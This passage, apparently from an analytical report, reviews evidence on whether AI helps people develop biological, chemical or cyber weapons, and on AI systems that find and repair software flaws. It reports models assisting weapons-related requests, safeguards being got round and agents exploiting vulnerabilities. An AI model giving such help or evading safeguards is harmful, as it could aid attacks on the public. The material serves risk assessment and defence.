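The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, where novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. The study used only 18 of these questions, so 28% would be five right answers. A few participants also found the questions online, and the researchers stopped using the set early. The gap is therefore weak evidence that human involvement helped.

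### What an accuracy of 17% means

Harsh marking accounts for some of the low scores. On many questions, participants had to pick every correct statement from a list, and a single mistake made the whole answer wrong. Someone guessing at random would get a list of four statements right about 6% of the time and a list of ten about 0.1% of the time. The novices who scored 5% on the virology test without AI may have been doing little better than guessing. AI users also came closer to the right answer when the researchers gave partial credit.

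An accuracy of 17% therefore doesn't mean a 17% chance of completing an experiment, let alone of making a weapon. The experts also scored low, though they can presumably complete experiments in their own laboratories, where they have more time, colleagues to ask and the chance to try again.

Low accuracy becomes a serious obstacle when a project needs several right answers. Suppose it depends on three questions as hard as these, and the chances of answering each correctly are independent. A novice with 5% accuracy would get all three right about once in 8,000 attempts, and one with 17% accuracy about once in 200. AI would have multiplied the chance of success by 39, but the novice would still fail more than 99% of the time. Real projects also involve easier questions, and people can correct mistakes they notice.

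These novices had trouble noticing mistakes. When they said they were 100% confident in an answer, those using AI were right only about 45% of the time, and those without it were right about 35% of the time.

The expert who writes an exam question has also already decided what the problem is and which facts matter. Someone whose experiment has failed has to notice the failure, work out which observations are relevant and describe them to the model. After getting an answer, they need the right equipment and materials, enough skill to carry out the advice, and a way to tell whether it worked. The study measured only the step from a well-described problem to a proposed answer.

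### Refusals by the models

An AI model read the participants' written notes and found that 89.6% of AI users did not mention struggling with refusals. The paper describes this as 89.6% reporting little difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. But the standard questions after each task did not ask about safeguards, so some of these users may have met refusals without mentioning them. The same automated reading recorded a refusal by a model for 22% of participants working without AI, which casts doubt on how well it identified refusals.

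The rise in accuracy is better evidence that safeguards did not stop the models from helping. Participants could also try another model if one refused a question. However, most of the questions were ones a biology student might ask. The longest task was more sensitive, and two of the four models that the researchers tested on it without human participants refused most or all of the requests. Safeguards might therefore have been a bigger obstacle to someone openly planning an attack.

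Scale AI suggests that plausible but wrong answers may deter misuse better than refusals, because users can recognise a refusal and look for a way round it. The study did not test this. Deliberately wrong answers would also mislead students and medical researchers who asked similar questions, and these users would not know to look elsewhere.

### The planning studies of 2024

Two earlier studies, both published in January 2024, tested whether AI helped people plan a biological attack on paper. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 12 teams of three play attackers in four invented scenarios. Four teams used only the internet, and eight also had one of two AI models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and experts in biology and security then rated each plan's feasibility on a nine-point scale.

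Plans made with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average than plans made without it, with a P value of 0.64. The teams' scores give a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, so the study could not rule out a moderate benefit. No plan was good enough to carry out. The highest score came from an extra team with experience in getting round safeguards, but its members relied mainly on published research for the biology. Their plan also did not go through the formal review that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

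OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet to answer written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on a ten-point accuracy scale than biologists without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it.

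These gains were not statistically significant after OpenAI tightened its threshold to account for making many comparisons. The company notes that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. The larger gain among experts does not show that they used AI better, because they had a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. Students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals.

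Soon afterwards, Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both studies were better seen as a guide for future research than as definitive findings. Their results are now weak evidence about current AI. GPT-4 could not search the web or use other tools in OpenAI's test, and one of the two models in RAND's study refused many detailed questions. By 2025, the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the virology test that Zhang and colleagues later gave to novices.

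Whatever the model's effect, OpenAI found that dangerous biological information was easier to find online than it had expected, yet biological attacks remained rare. It concluded that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely than a lack of information to be holding attackers back. Written tasks cannot test that conclusion, and Los Alamos National Laboratory pointed to their limits when it announced laboratory work with OpenAI.

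### Why AI helped less in the laboratory

Part of the gap between the two 2026 studies arises because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. In the Active Site laboratory trial, 55% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so even perfect success with AI would not have doubled the rate. Odds ratios do not have this ceiling, but the odds ratio for cell culture was only about 1.8, compared with 4.16 in the computer study. Chance may explain some of the remaining gap, because the laboratory trial was too small to measure the effect precisely.

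*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, concludes from the two studies that AI is removing the mental obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. The popularity of YouTube in the laboratory trial fits this view. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, better than text.

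Lack of practical skill probably explains some of the gap, but if it were the main obstacle, AI should have helped most with planning and least with hands-on work. In the laboratory trial, AI helped most with cell culture, which requires careful handling, and not at all with DNA assembly, where many people failed because they had planned badly. Participants could easily get step-by-step instructions for cell culture from the models, and these seem to have helped even people with little practical experience.

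Brent and McKelvey, who doubt that tacit knowledge is much of a barrier, got accurate guidance on a demanding laboratory procedure from three models released in 2024. But they are researchers, and a beginner might not have known what to ask or how to use the answers.

Poor questions were much less of a problem in the computer study because experts had written the questions in advance. Participants could paste these into a model, and about 81% of AI users asked a model directly for the answer to a key question. In the laboratory, novices had to describe their own problems, and badly worded questions brought worse advice. Their total AI use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens with no clear effect on success, which is consistent with the quality of the questions mattering more than the number.

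Better questions alone would not have let novices match the models. Novices in the computer study started with well-written questions and still got only about half as many answers right on the molecular biology test as the models did alone. They seem to have lost some of the benefit when deciding which of the models' answers to trust.

The third problem was that the models made mistakes. Even when working alone on well-written questions, they got about half of the molecular biology test wrong. In the laboratory trial, AI users made their first requests for DNA assembly materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right ones.

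Such mistakes matter more in a laboratory than in an exam, because one wrong choice in a plan can ruin an experiment in which everything else was right. A model could therefore do well on individual questions and still give a novice a plan that fails, and a fairly small improvement in its accuracy could make a large difference in the laboratory.

Model error has the most direct evidence, because the reanalysis of the participants' notebooks traced 27 DNA assembly failures to plans that could not have worked. That evidence covers only one task, and some of the bad plans began with a badly worded question, so model error and poor questions overlap as explanations. Better models would help with both, but they would do less to make up for a lack of practical skill.

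*From Protocol to Pipette* proposes an experiment that could help separate these explanations. Novices would design experiments with AI, and trained staff or an automated laboratory would carry them out. If most of the plans worked, practical skill would look like the main obstacle for novices working alone. If most failed, the problem would lie in the novices' questions or the AI's answers. The experiment would also resemble an option available to real attackers, who could pay a commercial laboratory to do the work, although the laboratory might notice what they were asking for.

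## Developers' weapons tests and the misuse they have reported

AI developers run their own quick tests before releasing a model, because they cannot wait a year for a laboratory trial of each one. They compare the results with capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI publish many of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic has also described five biological research projects on its service that it found worrying enough to investigate.

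### Thresholds and precaution

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could significantly help a stronger group, such as a moderately funded team with expert backing, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 with a new weapon.

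OpenAI divides the problem similarly. Under the April 2025 version of its framework, a model rates High if it could meaningfully help people with a basic relevant background create known biological or chemical threats. It rates Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could use connected equipment to make a biological threat without human involvement.

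In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, because it could not rule out that the model provided enough uplift to require them (*System card*, 2025). OpenAI took a similar step in July with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* says the company decided to treat the product as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

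Both decisions make sense if omitting a necessary safeguard is worse than adding an unnecessary one. Unnecessary safeguards frustrate some biologists, but a company can relax them later, while missing safeguards might contribute to a catastrophe that nobody could undo.

Tests at the time were also too small to give a confident answer. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), only one of seven developers, Anthropic, had reported such a trial by July 2025. The trial gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and compared groups using only the internet with groups that also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. A reassuring result from groups that small would not have justified lighter safeguards.

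Such precautions have since become routine. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* treats all three models in that family as High, and OpenAI made the same precautionary argument when it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Claude Mythos Preview had reached CB-1, but applied the protections anyway.

Anthropic says that once safeguards are in place, it may analyse less closely whether a model has crossed a threshold. The public may then learn less about how much uplift the model provides.

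The wording of the thresholds also lets companies interpret them broadly or narrowly. Anthropic acknowledges that many models already give the "significant help" that CB-2 describes if the phrase is read very literally, because they make scientists more productive in general. It interprets the threshold as requiring a change comparable to having a world-leading expert always available, and expects to revise the policy to match.

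### Trained biologists with Claude Mythos Preview

The Mythos Preview system card, published in April 2026, describes a trial with PhD-level biologists who had no expertise in biological weapons or defence. Each had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory plan for producing a virus. Other scientists had already published a method, so the trial tested whether people could assemble known information rather than invent something new.

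Six people had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the task alone five times. Graders scored each plan on a 96-point scale and checked it for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the whole procedure fail.

| Who wrote the plan | Plans | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
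| Biologists with Opus 4.5 (an earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Anthropic reports that people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better plans than those with only the internet. But nobody wrote a complete plan, and the best one still had two critical failures.

If all 18 critical failures were equally likely and independent of one another, a plan from a set averaging 4.3 failures would avoid every one of them less than 1% of the time. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 would be notable, and at an average of 1.8, about 15% of plans would contain no critical failure. A fairly small gain in accuracy could therefore produce many more usable plans. Anthropic adds that even a perfect plan would be difficult for experts to carry out.

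The comparison between models is less reliable. People with Opus 4.5 made fewer critical mistakes than people with the newer Opus 4.6. This might be due to chance, or to the Opus 4.5 group being able to spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. The Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 groups both had three days, so extra days can't explain Mythos Preview's lead, but the groups were small enough that chance could account for part of it.

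Discussions of the trial sometimes cite average scores of 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 without AI. Neither figure is in the text of the card, because Anthropic presents the scores in a chart. *RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of the card, gives a range from 0.27 for a control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview alone. The two sets of figures are compatible, since the earlier trial with Opus 4.5 had its own control group. If 0.64 and 0.37 are right, AI raised the average from about 36 points to about 61 out of 96.

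In a second trial, Anthropic gave ten similar biologists up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. The trial had no control group, so outside graders judged how much the model had helped. They judged that no plan both benefited greatly from AI and was likely to succeed. In some cases, the model elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it.

More than a dozen specialists also questioned the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median was 2, meaning the model would save an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, equivalent to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic regards a median of 2 as a meaningful sign of CB-1 ability. It would see a sign that CB-2 was plausible if at least a third of the specialists, and no fewer than three, gave the model a 4.

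Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview fell short of CB-2. It concluded the same about a later model, Claude Mythos 5, but called this "a much less clear judgment" and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a still later model, recommends new CB-2 tests, more trials with people and independent risk assessments. Larger trials look especially valuable, because a judgement this close is hard to make from groups of six to twelve.

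### GPT-6.2 and its outside testers

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, separates the biology tests for High from those for Critical. It also includes several exploratory tests of research ability, which Turner (2026) describes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*.

OpenAI ran two of these tests itself. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. The correct answers come from 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly, so the model cannot have learned them in training. But 21 results are too few to measure the model's accuracy precisely. If a model made a yes-or-no prediction for each and got 15 right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy would run from about 48% to 89%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. In the other test, EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent new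 prediction methods in computational biology, and OpenAI grades their accuracy and originality separately.

An outside company, Sequitur Research, tested how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone. The model had to design experiments on harmless organisms, operate instruments and recover from mistakes, in a project that would take several weeks in reality. OpenAI has not decided what result would be worrying, so for now the test cannot trigger stronger safeguards.

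OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to look for dangerous ideas in a version of the model without safeguards. They used simple, open-ended questions, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. OpenAI published only their overall verdict that the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. Withholding the details is reasonable, because they could direct attackers to harmful ideas, but readers then have to trust the judgement of two people. The verdict also applies less well to an expert who could steer the model with detailed questions.

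In independent tests by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a virology troubleshooting test, roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra, while experts scored 21.6% (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). The newer model scored lower than earlier ones on molecular biology and on highly specialised questions, and SecureBio saw no distinct jump in ability. The scores exclude questions the model refused, so they measure its knowledge rather than what an ordinary user could get from it.

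OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and also puts separate filters around them. SecureBio's most useful finding was that, with the filters off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests in a test about getting past security checks on DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. Versions with the full safeguards had refused every request throughout, but the early version would have refused few requests from an attacker who got round the filters.

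### Whether experts or novices matter more

Nearly all the laboratory evidence on uplift concerns novices, and some people who work on biosecurity think this is the wrong group to watch. Experts can check a model's answers, so they should benefit from better models before novices do. If developers wait until novices succeed in a laboratory, experts may already have had dangerous help for some time.

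Past attackers also had training. People with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. US investigators concluded that a senior biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

The main reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would kill on a huge scale if they could. That would be 300 people in a population of 300 million, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology PhDs. An expert would then have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to produce the same number of successful attacks.

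This calculation depends heavily on how likely novices are to succeed. If an expert succeeded in one of every 50 attempts, novices would become the larger danger when more than one in 75,000 of them could succeed. No trial of practical size could detect a chance that small. The calculation also assumes that experts are as likely as anyone else to want to kill, and that every attack would do equal damage, although an expert's might do more.

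The numbers are a good reason to take novices seriously, but expert trials could still give an earlier warning. People with a first degree in biology or chemistry form a large group between novices and experts. They outnumber PhDs and can use advice better than complete beginners can. Both companies wrote their lower thresholds with such people in mind.

Several of the specialists who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, though one warned that people may simply fail to notice errors outside their own subject. Even experts know little about most fields, so if the specialists are right, a biologist moving into a neighbouring field could gain more from the model than one who stays in their own.

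No public trial appears to have measured how much AI helps trained biologists in a wet lab. Experts differ more from one another than students do, so the stronger people in a small trial could easily end up in one group. Researchers could avoid this by having each expert work both with and without AI, as Basque and colleagues did in reverse engineering, but that would require two tasks of equal difficulty. Anthropic says it is supporting longer studies of how laboratory skills and tacit knowledge affect the risk.

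### Five research projects on Claude

In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could also support biological weapons. It withheld the names of their institutions and countries.

The first two cases involved research that could make viruses more dangerous. In one, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help applying for a grant to fund work at a military research institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days and later used other companies' models for questions that Claude would refuse.

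In the other case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, mainly about study design and data analysis. The filters restricted this work to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company estimates gave mostly clerical help.

In the third case, a user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, on how certain viruses evade the immune system. The filters let the work through because its stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

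The last two cases involved designing or modifying toxins on a computer, largely for medical purposes, in state-supported programmes. One researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of some substances vague in progress reports. The filters allowed most of this work too, because Anthropic had designed them to prevent novices from obtaining known catastrophic weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds.

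The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* therefore goes too far. In three of the five cases, Claude did much of what the users wanted before Anthropic banned them. There is also no public evidence that any of the users was trying to build a weapon, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm.

Anthropic was suspicious because of the subjects of the research, its links to state or military institutions and the secrecy around it. Each has a possible innocent explanation. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz, who points out that the pathogens in these cases are current public health threats and that armed forces study disease to protect their own troops. He thinks no one can tell from the cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. The secrecy may only mean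 that scientists in blocked countries wanted the same tools as their colleagues elsewhere.

A wider search by Anthropic supports this caution. It covered 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If scientists doing ordinary work also bypass the geographic controls, then bypassing them is weak evidence of a weapons purpose.

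Anthropic replies, in effect, that the scientists may not know the purpose of their own work. Thousands of researchers in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research. This is a fair warning, but it also means that even an innocent conversation with Claude could not clear a researcher of weapons work. Koblentz would look instead at a researcher's publications, the institution's funding and other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme.

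The cases are better evidence about who can get access to Claude than about uplift. The users were working scientists who could presumably have written grant applications without AI, and Anthropic does not see the cases as a sign of imminent threats. The first case also shows that one company's refusal may achieve little when a user can switch to another model. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not say which other model the platform used or whether that model answered.

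Anthropic concludes that filters alone cannot separate helpful from harmful use in such technical work, and that companies should offer their models' strongest biological abilities only to verified users. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) reports that the company already uses trust-based access for its life-science model. Verification would keep out people with false identities, but the scientists in the five cases were backed by real institutions, so companies would still have to decide which institutions to trust.

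### Chemical and nuclear weapons

There is much less public evidence on chemical weapons. Anthropic had two experts in chemical weapons defence question Mythos Preview, and reports that their findings resembled those for biology. The model's card describes no chemical trial with a control group. OpenAI rates biology and chemistry together. The card for its life-science model lists eight tests under that heading, but all eight appear from their titles to concern biology.

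SOFX's *Anthropic safety report finds AI model assisted chemical weapon development in testing* covers a February 2026 report in which Anthropic found that two Claude models had sometimes knowingly supported efforts to develop chemical weapons "in small ways" while operating a computer in tests. The finding shows that the models did not always refuse, but not that their help would have made any difference to someone with a search engine.

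Companies may have tested chemistry less because they expect biology to cause greater harm. A chemical weapon cannot spread from person to person as a virus can. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, whose top concern was biology capable of causing pandemics rather than chemical attacks. Although informed opinion cannot replace a trial, 70% of the same experts thought AI already made developing a biological weapon meaningfully more likely or would do so within two to three years.

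The public tests barely cover nuclear weapons or radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Anthropic's 2025 card for Opus 4 nominally covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but focused on biology, and the company's current chemical and biological (CB) thresholds leave out the other two. The GPT-6.2 card covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but has no nuclear category.

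Secrecy is part of the reason. Testers need to know the right answers to grade a model on weapon design, and governments classify much of that knowledge. People with security clearance can run such tests but cannot freely publish the results.

A nuclear weapon also needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which few organisations other than states can produce, so better advice removes less of the difficulty than it might in biology. A trial with harmless substitutes would leave out the difficulty of obtaining these materials. Their scarcity is less reassuring about radiological weapons, which do not need them, or about a state that already has them and wants help with engineering.

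Anthropic's threat report has no section on chemical or nuclear misuse, but that is only weak evidence that nobody tried. The report's closest case to a state-scale weapons project involves a group in northern Yemen that used Claude Code in place of human engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

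## DARPA's contest for finding and repairing software flaws automatically

The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025, tested whether AI systems could find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it with ARPA-H, a similar agency for health. They chose open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse, because hospitals, banks and utilities rely on it and many projects have little money for security.

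### Planted flaws and points for repairs

Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. Each finalist built a system that combined language models with conventional security tools. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include contest organisers and members of the winning team, reports that the systems ran on their own for about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on AI models.

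The organisers planted 63 flaws in real C and Java programs. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that a model could not recall a published repair. A system had to search a whole program in a third of the scored challenges, and in the rest it had to check a recent change, as a developer might before accepting new code.

A system earned one or two points for proving that a flaw existed by supplying an input that made the program fail. A working repair earned three to six points, with faster repairs earning more. Systems could also score by judging other tools' security warnings and by matching each repair to the right flaw.

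Systems lost few points for inaccuracy. If half of a system's submissions on a challenge were wrong, its score on that challenge fell by only about 6%. Wrong submissions would probably matter more to a volunteer maintainer who had to read them all.

### Results for seven systems together

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) across 54 million lines of code and repaired 43 (68%). In one place, the page describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found, but it must be a share of all the planted flaws, because 43 is 80% of 54. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* reported lower figures at the time, 77% found and 61% repaired, which DARPA later corrected because it had counted 70 planted flaws when there were 63.

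These percentages combine all seven systems, so someone running only one should expect lower figures. The winning system, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, scored nearly 80% more points than the runner-up, yet it failed on every challenge from one Java project. Much of its lead came from reliability, since two close rivals stopped scoring partway through, possibly because one very large program had filled their disks.

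The 54 discoveries were not all due to AI either. Zhang, Park and colleagues later tried ordinary fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws without a language model. The contest systems found 22 that fuzzing had missed, a better guide to what AI added than the full 54. The comparison is rough, because the fuzzing ran under laboratory conditions and did not have to handle dozens of challenges at once.

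DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, on the website of the runner-up, Trail of Bits, defines this as the cost per success. A success could be as small as a correct judgement about a warning, so $152 is not the price of a repair. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they repaired. This overstates the cost for a single system, because several teams often repaired the same flaw. Neither average includes the two years of work building the systems.

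The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARpA first counted 18, for which the teams had written 11 patches, and Zhang, Park and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patched. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that specialists eventually reproduced 27 issues, in projects including the widely used download tool cURL. Some had little or no security importance, and developers had already fixed others, so fewer than 27 were useful discoveries. The unplanted flaws are still better evidence of practical value than the planted ones, because the organisers did not choose them.

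### How to check a repair

Checking a patch usually takes three steps. The first is to run the input that triggered the flaw and confirm that the program no longer fails. The second is to run the program's existing tests to make sure its normal features still work. Finally, a maintainer reads the change and decides whether to accept it. The contest made the first step stricter by trying each patch against the triggering inputs from every team.

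A bad patch can pass the first two steps, because the known input may be only one of many ways to reach the flaw. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. One part of mruby sometimes arranged data incorrectly, and another part crashed when it read that data. An AI agent added a check where the crash happened, which stopped the reported crash but left the data wrong. Other functions could still crash in the same way, and some programs would now give wrong answers without warning.

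A patch can also remove the flaw but break a feature that no test covers. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) compares two repairs to a PHP function that produces a list of values. Both stopped the crash and passed the existing tests, but one rejected a combination of numbers and text that PHP is supposed to accept. Only a new test that PHP's developers had written alongside their own repair exposed the mistake.

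Patches that pass every automatic check are often wrong. Zhang, Park and colleagues gave the contest's planted flaws to two simpler AI agents, using models from around the time of the final. Experts examined the patches that passed every automatic check and judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of the other agent's 57 (46%) to be wrong. The top two contest systems did better, with 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. Both systems tested their patches against several inputs that triggered the flaw and had a model review its own work.

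Newer models still often produce repairs that stop a crash but are not valid. Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents on 213 repairs, using many extra inputs to check both security and normal behaviour. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97% of tasks but produced a valid repair in only 59%. The researchers deliberately chose flaws whose cause was not where the program crashed, so the gap is probably smaller for routine repairs.

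A human reviewer can catch many of these mistakes, but it takes time. Claude Code's patches for the contest flaws cost about $120 in AI usage and took a week of expert work to check. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes expert review as usually reliable but too slow for today's backlogs. If AI makes patches almost free, the number of people able to judge them will limit how many flaws a project can safely repair.

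### Whether AI is better at attack or repair

The contest could not compare attack with repair, because its systems only had to make a program fail, not use the failure to break in. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested eight AI agents on both attack and repair, using 40 real flaws in the same 25 software systems. Organisations had paid "bug bounties" (rewards for reporting flaws) of between $10 and $30,485 for them. The agents had to find flaws without being told what they were, and to exploit and repair flaws that were described to them, with up to three attempts at each task.

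| Agent | Found | Exploited | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| Codex with o4-mini | 5% | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Researchers' own agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |
| Researchers' own agent with o3 | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |

Codex with o3 repaired flaws worth $14,152 in bounties and found flaws worth $3,720. The researchers did not put a value on the exploits, because the harm from an attack is harder to price. Their total of $69,508 for repairs by all eight agents counts a bounty once for each agent that repaired the flaw.

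The commercial coding agents were clearly better at repair than attack. Their tools seem to account for much of the difference, since o3 repaired 90% of the flaws when run in Codex but only 35% when run in the researchers' own agent. Codex with o3 refused about 14% of the time, which may have lowered its exploit score.

The repair scores are probably too high as well. A patch passed if it blocked one known exploit and the system's other checks still succeeded, and the researchers acknowledge that such a patch might not fully remove the flaw. The agents also had a description of what to repair. Without one, even the best agent found a flaw in only one task out of eight, so in 2025 a defender could not rely on these agents to find flaws.

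In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) provide the closest update. They gave three agents 209 publicly known memory flaws and asked them to both attack and repair each one.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |

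GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did better at attack than at repair, while GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly better at repair, a difference that could be due to chance. The two OpenAI models ran in the same agent software, and GPT-5.5, the newer one, successfully attacked 40 more flaws but repaired only three more. If other models have followed the same pattern, attack has been improving faster than repair, but one pair of models is weak evidence for a trend. Both tasks were also fairly easy to pass, since an attack only had to trigger the flaw and a repair only had to stop it from being triggered.

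The same researchers tested agents in five software environments with flaws whose details and repairs were not public. The agents scored higher at repair in two environments and at attack in three. In a separate experiment, after the defending agent had stopped one exploit, another still worked in 92 of 524 tests, or about 18%. This is not a general failure rate, because some of the tests examined unfinished repairs and many came from the same sessions.

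Agents have become much better at finding the flaws they need to repair. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) gave 11 agents 250 tasks in real programs with newly planted flaws, without telling them what the flaws were or where to look. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, found and repaired the flaws in 67% of attempts, at an average cost of $1.85. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 58% of attempts, for about four cents. The improvement over BountyBench's 12.5% is too large to dismiss, although the results are not directly comparable because the flaws and scoring differ.

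The best agent's success rate rose to 79% when it had four attempts at each task. The benchmark has a hidden checker that identifies the successful attempt, but a maintainer with four plausible patches has to work out which one, if any, is right. An attacker usually knows at once whether an exploit has worked, so attackers can make better use of cheap, repeated attempts unless defenders get better at checking patches.

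BountyBench's clear lead for repair has not held up as a general result. By late 2026, whether agents were better at repairing flaws than exploiting them depended on the agent, the type of flaw and how strictly the researchers checked the patch. None of these tests measured uplift, meaning how much AI helps people, because the agents worked alone.

### The contest's tools after the final

DARPA arranged for all seven finalists to release their systems as open-source software. More than six months later, Chin, Kim and colleagues found in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were still largely unusable outside the teams that had built them. The systems depended on the contest's cloud setup, which no longer existed, and one of them, Atlantis, needed more than 20 rented cloud machines.

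Chin and colleagues, including members of Team Atlanta, built OSS-CRS, a framework that lets such systems run on an ordinary local machine. They adapted Atlantis to it and found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious, in eight projects. In April 2026 the framework moved to the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group that now also hosts the finalist system FuzzingBrain. Diecks (2026) says in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that the foundation will help people check reports and patches before they reach maintainers. Diecks cites a review of 630 AI-written patches in which 20–40% were wrong despite passing all automatic checks.

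The main known users of the tools are the teams that built them. Woeste reports that FuzzingBrain has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, and that maintainers have confirmed 43 of them and patched 36. Team Atlanta has used OSS-CRS to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, with nine fixed so far. Another finalist, 42-b3yond-6ug, has found 12 in the Linux kernel and related components, and ten elsewhere. Maintainers benefit from this work without running the tools, though each report also adds to their workload.

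DARPA and other agencies set aside another $1.4 million to encourage wider use. According to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025), the money is for teams that show they have deployed their systems in critical infrastructure projects.

General-purpose agents have overtaken the contest systems at writing patches. In tests by Shen and colleagues, Codex produced valid repairs in 59% of tasks and Atlantis in 48%, although Atlantis used the same OpenAI model alongside one from Anthropic and had four times the budget. The second- and third-placed systems managed 43% and 30%. A maintainer who already has a good bug report may do better with an ordinary coding agent. The contest systems still offer an advantage to a maintainer without such a report, because they can search for a flaw, prove it exists and test the repair in a single process.

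## Project Glasswing and early access for defenders

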